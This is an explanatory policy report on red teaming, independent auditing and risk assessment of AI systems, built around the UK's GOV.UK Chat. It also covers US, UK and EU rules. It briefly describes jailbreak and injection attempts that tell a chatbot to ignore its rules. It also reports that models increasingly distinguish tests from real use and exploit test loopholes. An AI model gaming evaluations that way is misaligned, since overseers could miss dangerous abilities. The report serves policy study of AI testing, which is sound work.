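# Red teaming, independent auditing and risk assessment of AI systems in government policy

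## What the three checks are and which fields they came from

Risk assessment, red teaming and auditing are three ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies what harm a system could cause, estimates how likely and severe that harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm, so that its builders can fix the flaws. In an audit, someone gathers evidence on whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria, then reports a conclusion. All three practices are older than AI. Policymakers took the terms from military planning, accountancy, nuclear engineering and a few other fields, and the terms became less precise in the process.

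### A chatbot that answers questions about benefits

A government department might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, such as who qualifies, how much they get, and what happens if they take a part-time job. It would pay a company for access to a large language model (a program that learned to write replies from huge amounts of text) rather than train its own, and build the chatbot around that model. The UK government runs a similar service, GOV.UK Chat, which uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its launch in the government's phone app in May 2026.

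The department's risk assessors would ask what could go wrong and whether the department can tolerate it. The chatbot might tell a carer that she earns too much to claim when she doesn't, and she might never find out. It might reveal somebody's personal details. A prankster might get it to write something obscene, which would embarrass the minister but cost claimants no money. The assessors have to rank these risks. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's public record of the real chatbot from October 2025, lists two risks: inaccurate answers, and "jailbreaking", where a user tricks the chatbot into producing something outside its intended use. The record describes the safeguards against each but gives no figures for likelihood or severity, so an outsider can't tell why the team found the remaining risk acceptable.

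A red team would ask whether somebody can make these things happen. Its members might pose as claimants who lie about what an adviser told them, or paste in instructions for the chatbot to ignore its rules. Civil servants from across government "tried their hardest to break the system" before the public saw the early prototype of GOV.UK Chat, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

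An auditor would ask whether the department did what it said it would do, and whether that meets a standard. If the department has promised that staff will read 100 conversations every week, the auditor asks for their notes. A department can keep a weak promise and pass the audit while its chatbot keeps giving bad answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see the same problem with AI companies. Confirming a claim as trivial as "we thought about safety" is of little use, so they want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well.

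Each check can inform the others. Suppose the department's red team finds that when a user falsely says an adviser has already approved the claim, the chatbot agrees that the user qualifies in 12 attempts out of 200, or 6%. The department expects 50,000 conversations a month and guesses that 2% of users will say something similar. That makes 1,000 conversations and about 60 wrong confirmations a month. The 6% is shaky because testers, unlike ordinary claimants, look for wordings that make the chatbot fail. But the red team has shown that the problem exists, so the risk assessors can turn to whether 60 is tolerable. The assessors' work should also guide the red team. If wrongly discouraging a carer is the worst harm on their list, the red team should spend its week testing for that rather than for obscenities. An auditor can then verify both pieces of work by checking whether the 200 attempts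 took place, whether they used the version that went live, whether anyone fixed the flaw, and whether the assessors revised their estimate afterwards.

### The model, the system and who answers for them

The language model the department buys is only one part of its chatbot. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that many of them blur the boundary between "model" and "system". For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act similarly, and counts the interface as a component of the system.

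GOV.UK Chat has many parts besides its model, which was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as of the October 2025 record. The Government Digital Service added a store of roughly 100,000 web pages, split into about 700,000 pieces, and a search step that finds the pieces closest in meaning to a user's question. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes further parts: a router that separates greetings and requests for advice from real questions, a guardrail that blocks unsuitable questions before the model answers, and another that screens the answer before the user sees it. A wrong answer about benefits could come from an outdated page, a search that fetched the wrong page, or a model that misread the right one. An overcautious guardrail could also block a correct answer.

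So a test of the bare model can make the whole system look worse or better than it is. The model may produce something harmful that the second guardrail would have caught, or it may pass the test even though the search step would feed it last year's rates. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize most current AI red teaming for looking for flaws in models and neglecting the products and people around them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

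The boundary also affects who has to fix a problem. The AI company is the model's developer. The department is both the chatbot's developer and its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The department can correct a web page, rewrite the chatbot's instructions or tighten a guardrail, but it cannot retrain the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene materials. The court did not blame the underlying model, because components the developers had added caused it to produce the material. In a less clear-cut Italian case in 2023, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training, then let it return once its developer, OpenAI, had added disclosures to the service. The disclosures did not address personal data that the model might already have absorbed.

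Who does the checking also matters. An organisation performs an internal check on itself, while a third-party check comes from a body that neither built the system nor belongs to the organisation. The red teaming of GOV.UK Chat fell between the two. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped with it, and the institute sits in the same ministry as the Government Digital Service. Its testers were outside the product team, which is useful, but they were not strictly a third party. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group was a third party when it tried the chatbot. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports the group's finding that the tool can help people find the right page, though its accuracy may still be limited.

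That finding is slightly at odds with the official score. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives an accuracy of 90% across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest measurement. Its assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. Both can be true, since an average over all topics can hide weak results in one, and even at 90%, one answer in ten falls short.

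Part of the evidence behind such a score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The team pairs the questions with ideal answers, and both a second language model and human experts grade the chatbot's responses. Because the questions stay the same, the team can compare successive versions of the chatbot. A red team works without a fixed list, changing its approach when an attack fails, and mostly reports failures that nobody had thought to put in the benchmark. The Government Digital Service also counted 508 jailbreak attempts by users during its public pilots, all of which the guardrails stopped. That count came from monitoring the chatbot in use, and those users may have lacked the skill and patience of a hired red team.

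An auditor needs criteria, which can come from guidance, technical standards or law. Guidance is advice that a department may ignore. A technical standard is a detailed specification that experts agree on in a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract gives it legal effect. A law is binding, and might require the benefits chatbot to be accurate enough for its purpose. A standard would then specify how to measure accuracy and on how many questions. The EU has divided the work this way. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the European Commission has instructed two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards that the EU's AI Act relies on. Where no standard exists, an auditor can still apply the law's general wording or the department's own policies, but has to rely more on judgement.

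### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, uses the term more broadly for any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, including devil's advocates who never play an enemy. The review's best example was a US Navy programme, dating from the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might find American missile submarines. Its staff had detailed access to the submarine programme and stable funding, and they answered to a senior official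 outside that programme's chain of command. The Pentagon's wider record with red teams was "mixed at best". Some teams began without a clear objective, some started telling their sponsors what they wanted to hear, and others were so removed from decision-making that nobody used their findings.

Computer security took up red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified systems to find their weaknesses. The teams aimed to break in and show how they had done it. Penetration testing is a closely related practice with the same aim. Hired experts combine small weaknesses until they can steal data or take control, then report the flaws in order of severity and suggest repairs.

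With AI, the goal widened. In August 2023, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, competed to make eight language models misbehave. They typed messages to get the models to, for instance, confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or give away a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this kind of work might involve no hacking and is more like stress testing than a simulated break-in. Official usage has widened too. The *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it simply as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that similar wording in a 2023 US executive order could cover almost any test.

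With this wider meaning, readers can't tell from the term "red teaming" alone what was tested. One red team might spend a month trying to get the benefits chatbot to insult or misadvise claimants. Another might spend the month trying to steal the stored conversations, which the government keeps for 12 months in the case of GOV.UK Chat. Either could truthfully report that it had red-teamed the chatbot. Red teams also tend to omit an older part of the job, which is asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Majumdar and colleagues want them to ask this before anyone writes code, but people given a finished chatbot to attack are rarely in a position to do so.

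### Two traditions of auditing

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders had invested in large firms that other people ran, and they wanted someone besides the managers to vouch for the accounts. The first bodies to certify independent auditors appeared soon afterwards. Safety auditing developed separately, from the dangerous workplaces of industrial Britain. Safety auditors compare what a business does with its own policies and the law, much as an auditor would do with the benefits chatbot.

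Social scientists use the word differently, and since the 1950s have called a field experiment an "audit study", often when it looks for discrimination. In a 2004 study that Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under black-sounding ones. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The US housing department, HUD, has released four national studies on the same principle, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. Matched pairs of testers, one white and one from a minority, ask about homes, and researchers compare how they are treated. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) uses "paired testing" and "audits" for the same method.

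Both traditions carried over to AI. An auditor in the accounting tradition would need the department's cooperation to get its test logs and minutes. Without telling the department, a social scientist could send the chatbot the same question about housing costs from 500 invented claimants, half writing fluent English and half writing as beginners, and compare the answers. Mökander notes that professional auditors aim to produce comfort, while many researchers who run audit studies set out to expose an injustice.

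Neither tradition could supply agreed rules for auditing AI. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established reporting standards, under independence rules that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) traces back two hundred years, but AI has no accepted equivalent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of AI systems, counts more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents never specify the auditor's role. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations, meaning tests of what a system does, than to formal audits. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same benefits chatbot without either making a mistake, because one tested it for accuracy and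 the other for fairness, using different methods. Even under shared rules, they might differ in how much they accepted without checking, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by level of assurance.

### Risk assessment, from reactors and pesticides

In March 1972 an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, about a study that would estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task mind-boggling. Engineers had almost no major accidents to count, so the method is to break an accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. The commission had a stake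 in the answer because it also promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the finished 1975 study drew such severe criticism that the regulator disavowed its executive summary. A major reactor accident later revived interest in the method.

Environmental regulators took up risk assessment to deal with chemicals. According to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), US agencies had no explicit or scientifically justified method for analysing risk until the mid- to late 1970s. The disputes that followed led Congress to ask for a review, which produced a 1983 report known as the Red Book. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still follows its principles. The report separated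 the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of what to do about it. AI policy often calls both risk assessment, which makes it easier for an organisation that wants to launch a product to let that wish influence its estimate of the risk.

Applying the reactor engineers' method to the department's chatbot shows which data are missing. For a claimant to lose money, the chatbot has to give a wrong answer, and the claimant has to skip the linked page that would correct it and then act on the error. The department can measure the first step, as the Government Digital Service did when it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions for the app trial of GOV.UK Chat. If 10% of answers were wrong, half of users skipped the page and a fifth of those acted on the mistake, 1% of answers would end in harm. If nine in ten skipped it and half of those acted, the figure would be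 4.5%. Reactor engineers could look up how often a pump fails to start, but nobody keeps records of how often people read a chatbot's answer and decide not to claim.

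## How governments took up the three checks and explained them to the public

By 2019 many technology companies had adopted ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. That April a group of researchers held a workshop on the problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out their proposals a year later. The paper had 59 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google and Intel. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that somebody could check against evidence. For example, a benefits department that promises to delete every conversation after 12 months has made a verifiable claim, because an inspector can look for older ones, whereas a promise to take privacy seriously can't be checked in this way.

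Brundage and colleagues recommended both red teaming and third-party auditing. Developers could start running red team exercises and sharing their tools at once, but for auditing the paper asked only for a task force to study how to carry it out and pay for it. It also treated red teaming as a way for a developer to show that it had considered how people might misuse its system, a purpose missing from later government definitions. A red team that finds nothing can still serve that purpose. Brundage and colleagues did not expect verification to be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments would still have to give companies reasons to act in the public interest.

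Three months before that paper appeared, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presented a framework for internal audits, which a company carries out on its own algorithms. Internal auditors have access to the code and the people who wrote it, but they work for the company they are judging. Outside auditors are freer to criticise but have a harder time getting access, because much of what they need is secret. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes how outside auditors in other industries see the restricted material, then either vouch for the company's claims or release the information in anonymous or aggregated form. An auditor of the benefits chatbot could read thousands of private conversations and publish only the share of wrong answers. According to the paper, cryptography could let auditors check some claims without seeing the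 data at all.

### From voluntary frameworks to an executive order

The US government's first documents on the subject were not binding. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out principles on safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and access to a human alternative. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) classes all of these principles as nonbinding. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for managing risks throughout a system's life.

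Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, quotes a joint US–EU statement that NIST's framework "is not a compliance mechanism" and can help organisations determine what level of risk they accept. The benefits department could use it to think through the 60 wrong confirmations a month that its red team's results implied, but would not learn from it whether 60 was too many. Goodman warns that standards generally have this limitation when they explain how to measure a risk without setting a maximum. If a company follows such a standard, neither the government nor the public can assume that its risks are under control.

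In May 2023 the White House secured promises from leading developers to submit their models to public testing at DEF CON. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information with one another and the government, invest in cybersecurity, reward outsiders for finding and reporting problems, and watermark AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed up in September.

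On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was legally binding, mainly on federal agencies. It covered safety, security, civil rights, procurement and the government's own use of AI, and it required NIST to develop guidance on testing. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. On the same day the G7 governments released a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which came out of talks begun at their Hiroshima summit. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) was also published that month, just before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. It lists nine kinds of safety practice, six of which match what companies had promised the White House in July.

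Goodman's report followed in March 2024. She was its principal author, working with staff of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA had asked the public 34 questions about how to hold AI companies to account, and an employee read all of the more than 1,400 comments it received. About 1,250 came from individuals. Of the roughly 175 from organisations, 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from research bodies. The report recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed, which went further than anything in the Blueprint or NIST's framework.

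### What survived the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A new order, number 14179, called instead for a plan to strengthen US leadership in AI and remove barriers to its development. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy.

Prabhakar and colleagues found that, as of August 2026, NIST still maintained its framework, federal agencies still had their powers under older laws, and states supplied many of the binding rules. The framework, published nine months before the order, had never depended on it, and neither had the company commitments of July 2023. Both were voluntary, and both outlasted the order, which had legal force. NIST's glossary also describes red teaming in much the same words as the order did. NTIA's recommendations were not binding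 either, but the one on audit guidelines relied partly on work that the order had assigned to NIST.

The UK changed course more quietly. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute, and narrowed the institute's stated role to grave threats to security. The UK's 2023 list had also included tests for societal harms such as bias and discrimination, but "testing" may no longer cover those harms in British statements made after the change.

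### Four definitions of red teaming

The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It described the testing as often done in a controlled environment with the developer, and mostly by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks from misuse. The UK government described red teaming more narrowly, as looking at a system "from the perspective of an adversary" to learn how someone could compromise or misuse it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation of a system's safety and security.

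Goodman defines red teaming in two ways in the same report. Her glossary repeats the order's wording, which has testers working with developers. In her chapter on evaluations, she describes red teaming as the work of "outside researchers using adversarial tactics to stress test AI systems".

These differences would determine whether the benefits department could say it had red-teamed its chatbot. Suppose the department's own staff spend a week trying to trick the chatbot into approving false claims. Separately, a charity with no ties to the department asks the chatbot honest questions from carers and counts the wrong answers.

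| Definition | Who tests | What they do | Staff try to trick the chatbot | Charity asks honest questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order | Anyone, often with the developer | Structured testing for flaws | Counts | Counts |
| UK government | Anyone | Take an adversary's view | Counts | Does not count |
| CISA | A third party | Evaluate safety and security | Does not count | Counts, if bad advice is a safety problem |
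| Goodman's chapter on evaluations | Outside researchers | Use adversarial tactics | Does not count | Does not count |

No two rows have the same pair of answers. The order's wording is the broadest, and Geiger and Chopra criticized it for that. The UK's wording leaves out unintended harm, such as a carer being told that she earns too much to claim. But the UK document also recommends "model evaluations", such as benchmarks, which it treats as an alternative to red teaming, so the omission matters less than it appears to. CISA's wording excludes the testing that companies do on themselves, which is a problem for companies that want credit for that testing.

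None of the four definitions sets a minimum number of attempts, requires a team to test the version the public will use, or requires anyone to fix the problems the team finds. The UK document covers such matters in its detailed advice, but a company can quote a definition without following the advice.

Goodman reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, which excludes the internal audits that Raji and colleagues proposed. The UK document, by contrast, allows developers to audit their own training data, alongside outsiders. When a company announces that its model "passed an audit", readers therefore need to know who did the auditing to understand the claim.

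### Chains, balance sheets and menus

Most people who read these documents had never tested an AI system, so officials had to explain why the checks mattered. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), the short web version of Goodman's report, presents accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information, which includes documents, disclosures and access to the system. Evaluators then use this information to audit or red-team the system, and their findings lead to consequences through regulation, legal liability or the loss of customers.

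The chain shows how a check can achieve nothing even when the people doing it did their jobs. In Goodman's example, red team members who had to sign nondisclosure agreements may find a serious flaw and be unable to tell anyone who could act on it. The information link can also fail. Goodman points out that publishing facts about a system does not by itself make anyone accountable, and one company told NTIA that disclosure rules without consequences could be a "decoy".

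For the benefits chatbot, the problem is mostly in the last stage, consequences. A firm that dislikes its accounting software can buy another product, but a carer cannot claim her benefits from a different government. Market pressure therefore cannot protect her, and she depends on a regulator, a court or an appeal. NTIA's diagram shows liability, regulation and the market side by side, so it is easy to overlook that only one or two of them exist for some systems.

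NTIA's other main way of explaining AI auditing was to compare it with the auditing of company accounts. As Goodman explains, a standards body writes the rules for assessing a business's financial disclosures, and an independent, certified professional applies them. In the United States, the private Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, recognises them. Another board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, registers and inspects audit firms and can punish them. Commenters suggested copying several of these features for AI. For example, public companies that work with AI could report each year on how effective their internal controls over AI risk are, and an auditor would have to attest to the report.

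The comparison with financial auditing is useful for general readers, who know roughly what audited accounts are and why investors want them. It also shows how many rules and institutions an auditor's signature depends on. But it can lead readers to expect more than an AI audit delivers. Investors can rely on the figures in sound accounts, but the company may still be a terrible investment. An audit that only verifies a developer's claims has the same limit, and Goodman distinguishes it from one that judges the system by outside criteria. She notes that checking claims is easier because the answer can be a yes or no, and consumer protection law already punishes false claims.

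The comparison also presents accountants in a favorable light. PwC, one of the largest audit firms, told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as "the gold standard", and much of Goodman's account draws on its comment. But PwC also acknowledged that the system was "a child of crisis", with the first audit requirements following the crash of 1929 and tougher ones following the collapse in the early 2000s of Enron, which had auditors. Goodman judges that the system has been "relatively effective".

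Other writers drew comparisons with other industries. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety, which recent crashes had shown to be imperfect, rather than manufacturers' publicity campaigns. The UK government mentioned the leaflets in medicine packets and the nutritional information on food, and NTIA also proposed "nutrition labels" for AI. Goodman adds Energy Star, the US label for energy-saving appliances. Labels are the easiest of these comparisons to understand and probably the least accurate. Anyone with a meter can measure how many kilowatt-hours a fridge uses in a year and get about the same figure, but the qualities in NIST's description of trustworthy AI, which include safety, security, privacy and fairness, have no common unit.

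The UK government called its document "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and told readers not to treat it as policy that the government must enact. Officials did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and they accepted that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. They had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and they intended the document to help readers judge those policies.

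The text under those disclaimers, by contrast, consists largely of instructions in bold type, such as to give external evaluators sufficient time and to prepare to pause training if a model crosses a risk threshold without the agreed safeguards. A reader who skips the introduction could easily mistake the document for a rulebook. It contains the most specific advice that any of these governments had published, but someone who reads only the introduction might dismiss it as a list of ideas and miss that advice. A company could adopt two of the nine practices and truthfully say that it had drawn on the UK government's document.

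The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations and describes the merits of testing and risk management as still uncertain. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, and 58 co-authors had earlier told developers what they should do in the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

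This allows its authors to report problems with a check without having to defend it. They write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They also report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which explain how a developer will manage severe risks. Most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

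The panel of national nominees gave only technical feedback on the report and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Readers can still get the impression that the report endorses particular measures. In one of its forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes on behalf of his government that the report "highlights practical approaches", among them model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

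### Engineers or auditors

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, objected to NTIA's call for compulsory evaluations the day it was published. Omaar, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, and "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar also argued that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks because these adapt more easily to a fast-changing technology and deal with its risks more effectively.

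Omaar gave no figures, but some of NTIA's commenters did. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group, which favoured mandatory measures for the most capable systems, replied in effect that this was modest beside the cost of developing AI. Both can be right because companies differ so much in size. A $300,000 audit would cost a ten-person start-up roughly as much as employing one or two engineers for a year. For a company that spends $300 million on a model, the same audit would add 0.1% to the cost. Omaar's objection is therefore strong against a rule that covers every AI business but weak against one that covers only the largest developers.

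Goodman would require audits only for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety, so NTIA's proposal would not cover everyone. She also reports several ideas for containing the cost. For instance, auditors could build on companies' existing internal checks or share common standards instead of each devising their own.

Goodman's main argument for compulsion is that companies judge themselves too kindly. She grants that internal evaluators know the system and that, in 2024, their methods were more mature than those of outsiders. But companies often keep the results to themselves, and a firm that certifies its own software has a conflict of interest. She also thinks developers should have to show that a system works as claimed before others discover that it doesn't. Some commenters were frustrated that technology companies had regulated themselves for decades.

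Some of the difficulties Goodman concedes are bigger problems for her case than the cost. Auditors had few agreed standards to apply, and one research group told NTIA that only a handful of people and organisations were able to audit the most advanced models. Requiring audits when so few can carry them out might produce bad ones. Goodman had helped coin the term "audit-washing" for one such result, in which a company uses weak criteria to make its system look better than it is. The software industry's trade group, BSA, offered a compromise in which the law would require companies to assess their high-risk systems but not to bring in outsiders. That would address the shortage of auditors, but companies would still have a conflict of interest in assessing their own systems.

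The two sides disagree most about how a competent auditing profession develops. Goodman accepted that the government might have to delay its requirements while the field matured, but she expected the prospect of requirements to help it mature faster. The UK government also called the market for third-party audits "nascent" and thought it would grow as more organisations used them, but did not say they should be required to. Omaar would presumably see the growth itself as a drawback, since the new auditors could have been building things. None of the three supported their 2024 predictions with evidence from AI, where compulsory audits were still rare.

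### Five questions for reading a policy document

Five questions help readers judge documents like these: who must act, which systems are covered, what standard applies, who sees the result, and what follows from a bad one. Readers can often answer the first from the wording. "Developers must" creates a duty for developers, "agencies should" passes the matter to agencies, and "systems should undergo testing" leaves out who is responsible.

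NTIA's recommendation on audits sounds firm. It would have federal agencies use their existing powers, or new ones, to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems.

| Question | What to look for | NTIA's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act? | The subject of the verb, and whether the verb is "must", "should" or "could" | Federal agencies "should". Developers need do nothing until an agency acts. |
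| On which systems? | A list, a number or an adjective | "High-risk" ones, which someone would have to identify case by case from how people use them |
| By what standard? | A named standard or a pass mark | None. A separate recommendation asks agencies to help create audit guidelines. |
| Who sees the result? | The public, a regulator, customers or only the company | Not stated. A separate recommendation proposes a national register of audits, which the full report limits to "disclosable" ones. |
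| What follows from a bad result? | A fine, a repair, a delay or a ban | Not stated. The recommendation mentions certification, which an evaluator could presumably refuse. |

The recommendation answers the first two questions loosely and leaves the rest open. That is normal for advice to a government, which is supposed to fill in the details later, but it would be a serious defect in a law.

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a more formal way to do this. Evaluators use their August 2026 framework to score a government's AI policies as a whole against 25 criteria. One criterion has separate scores, from 1 to 5, for independent audits and red teaming.

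| Score | Independent audits | Red teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Encouraged, not mandatory | Encouraged, not defined |
| 3 | Mandatory for some high-risk uses | Mentioned, with some guidelines |
| 4 | Mandatory for most high-risk uses | Clearly defined requirements |
| 5 | Mandatory for all high-risk uses, strongly encouraged elsewhere | Comprehensive requirements, with specific methods and scenarios |

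On this scale NTIA's recommendation scores a 2 for audits because it encourages them but makes none mandatory. It would have scored at least a 3 if agencies had carried it out, since NTIA wanted compulsory evaluation "in some circumstances". Red teaming is harder to score. The recommendation alone scores a 1 because it doesn't mention red teaming. Goodman's report as a whole encourages red teaming and defines it, so the description for a 2 doesn't fit, but it gives too little practical guidance for a clear 3. Two careful evaluators could disagree here. Prabhakar and colleagues expect such disagreement and tell evaluators to score separately and keep a record of their first scores.

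The UK's menu would also get a 2 for audits, but it deserves a 3 for red teaming because it explains when to test and what to look for. The menu thus scores better than the NTIA recommendation, even though it was explicitly not policy, because the audit column measures obligation while the red-teaming column mostly measures detail. The framework scores legal force separately, and there the EU's AI Act gets a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance gets a 2. A country's red-teaming score is therefore best quoted alongside its score for legal force.

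Both scales also omit access and remedies, although Prabhakar and colleagues write, when they introduce the criterion, that it considers whether reviewers have enough independence and access and whether a bad finding leads to a remedy. A government could plausibly score 5 for audits by making them compulsory for every high-risk system, even if companies were free to ignore the findings.

All of this has little effect on the overall score. Each of the framework's five categories counts for 20% of the total, the red-teaming and auditing criterion for 20% of its category, and independent audits for 25% of that criterion, so audits make up 1% of the total. If a government that had never mentioned audits made them compulsory for every high-risk system, its mark for audits would rise from 1 to 5 and its overall score by 0.04 points. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category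 results and the evidence behind them. They have not yet scored any country's full set of policies.

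## Which checks the law now requires, and of whom

By December 2026 the European Union, China and three US states had passed binding rules that cover at least one of the three checks: red teaming, independent auditing and risk assessment. Nearly all of these rules require a developer to assess risks. Far fewer require anyone to test a model by attacking it. Among the US laws on frontier developers, only Illinois's requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Much of this could still change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal audit and override the state laws, and the EU has postponed some of its deadlines.

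| Regime | Who is covered | What is required | From when | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses or in regulated products | Continuous risk management, testing, a check against the Act (mostly by the provider itself) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Regulators, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
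| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers of models above about 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI rules | Public services that can sway opinion | Security assessment with pass marks | August 2023 | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
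| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published risk framework and assessments, no audit | 1 January 2026 | The public, with redactions; state officials for incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, no audit | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
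| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit | The public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill, not law) | Frontier developers, in three sizes | Risk framework, yearly audit, continuing outside assessment for the largest | Mostly one year after enactment | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

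### The EU's two sets of duties

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates most systems according to their use. Its high-risk category includes systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. For as long as a high-risk system is in use, its provider (the Act's term for the developer) must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add safeguards, and test the system against measures chosen beforehand. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable. Like NIST's framework, the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

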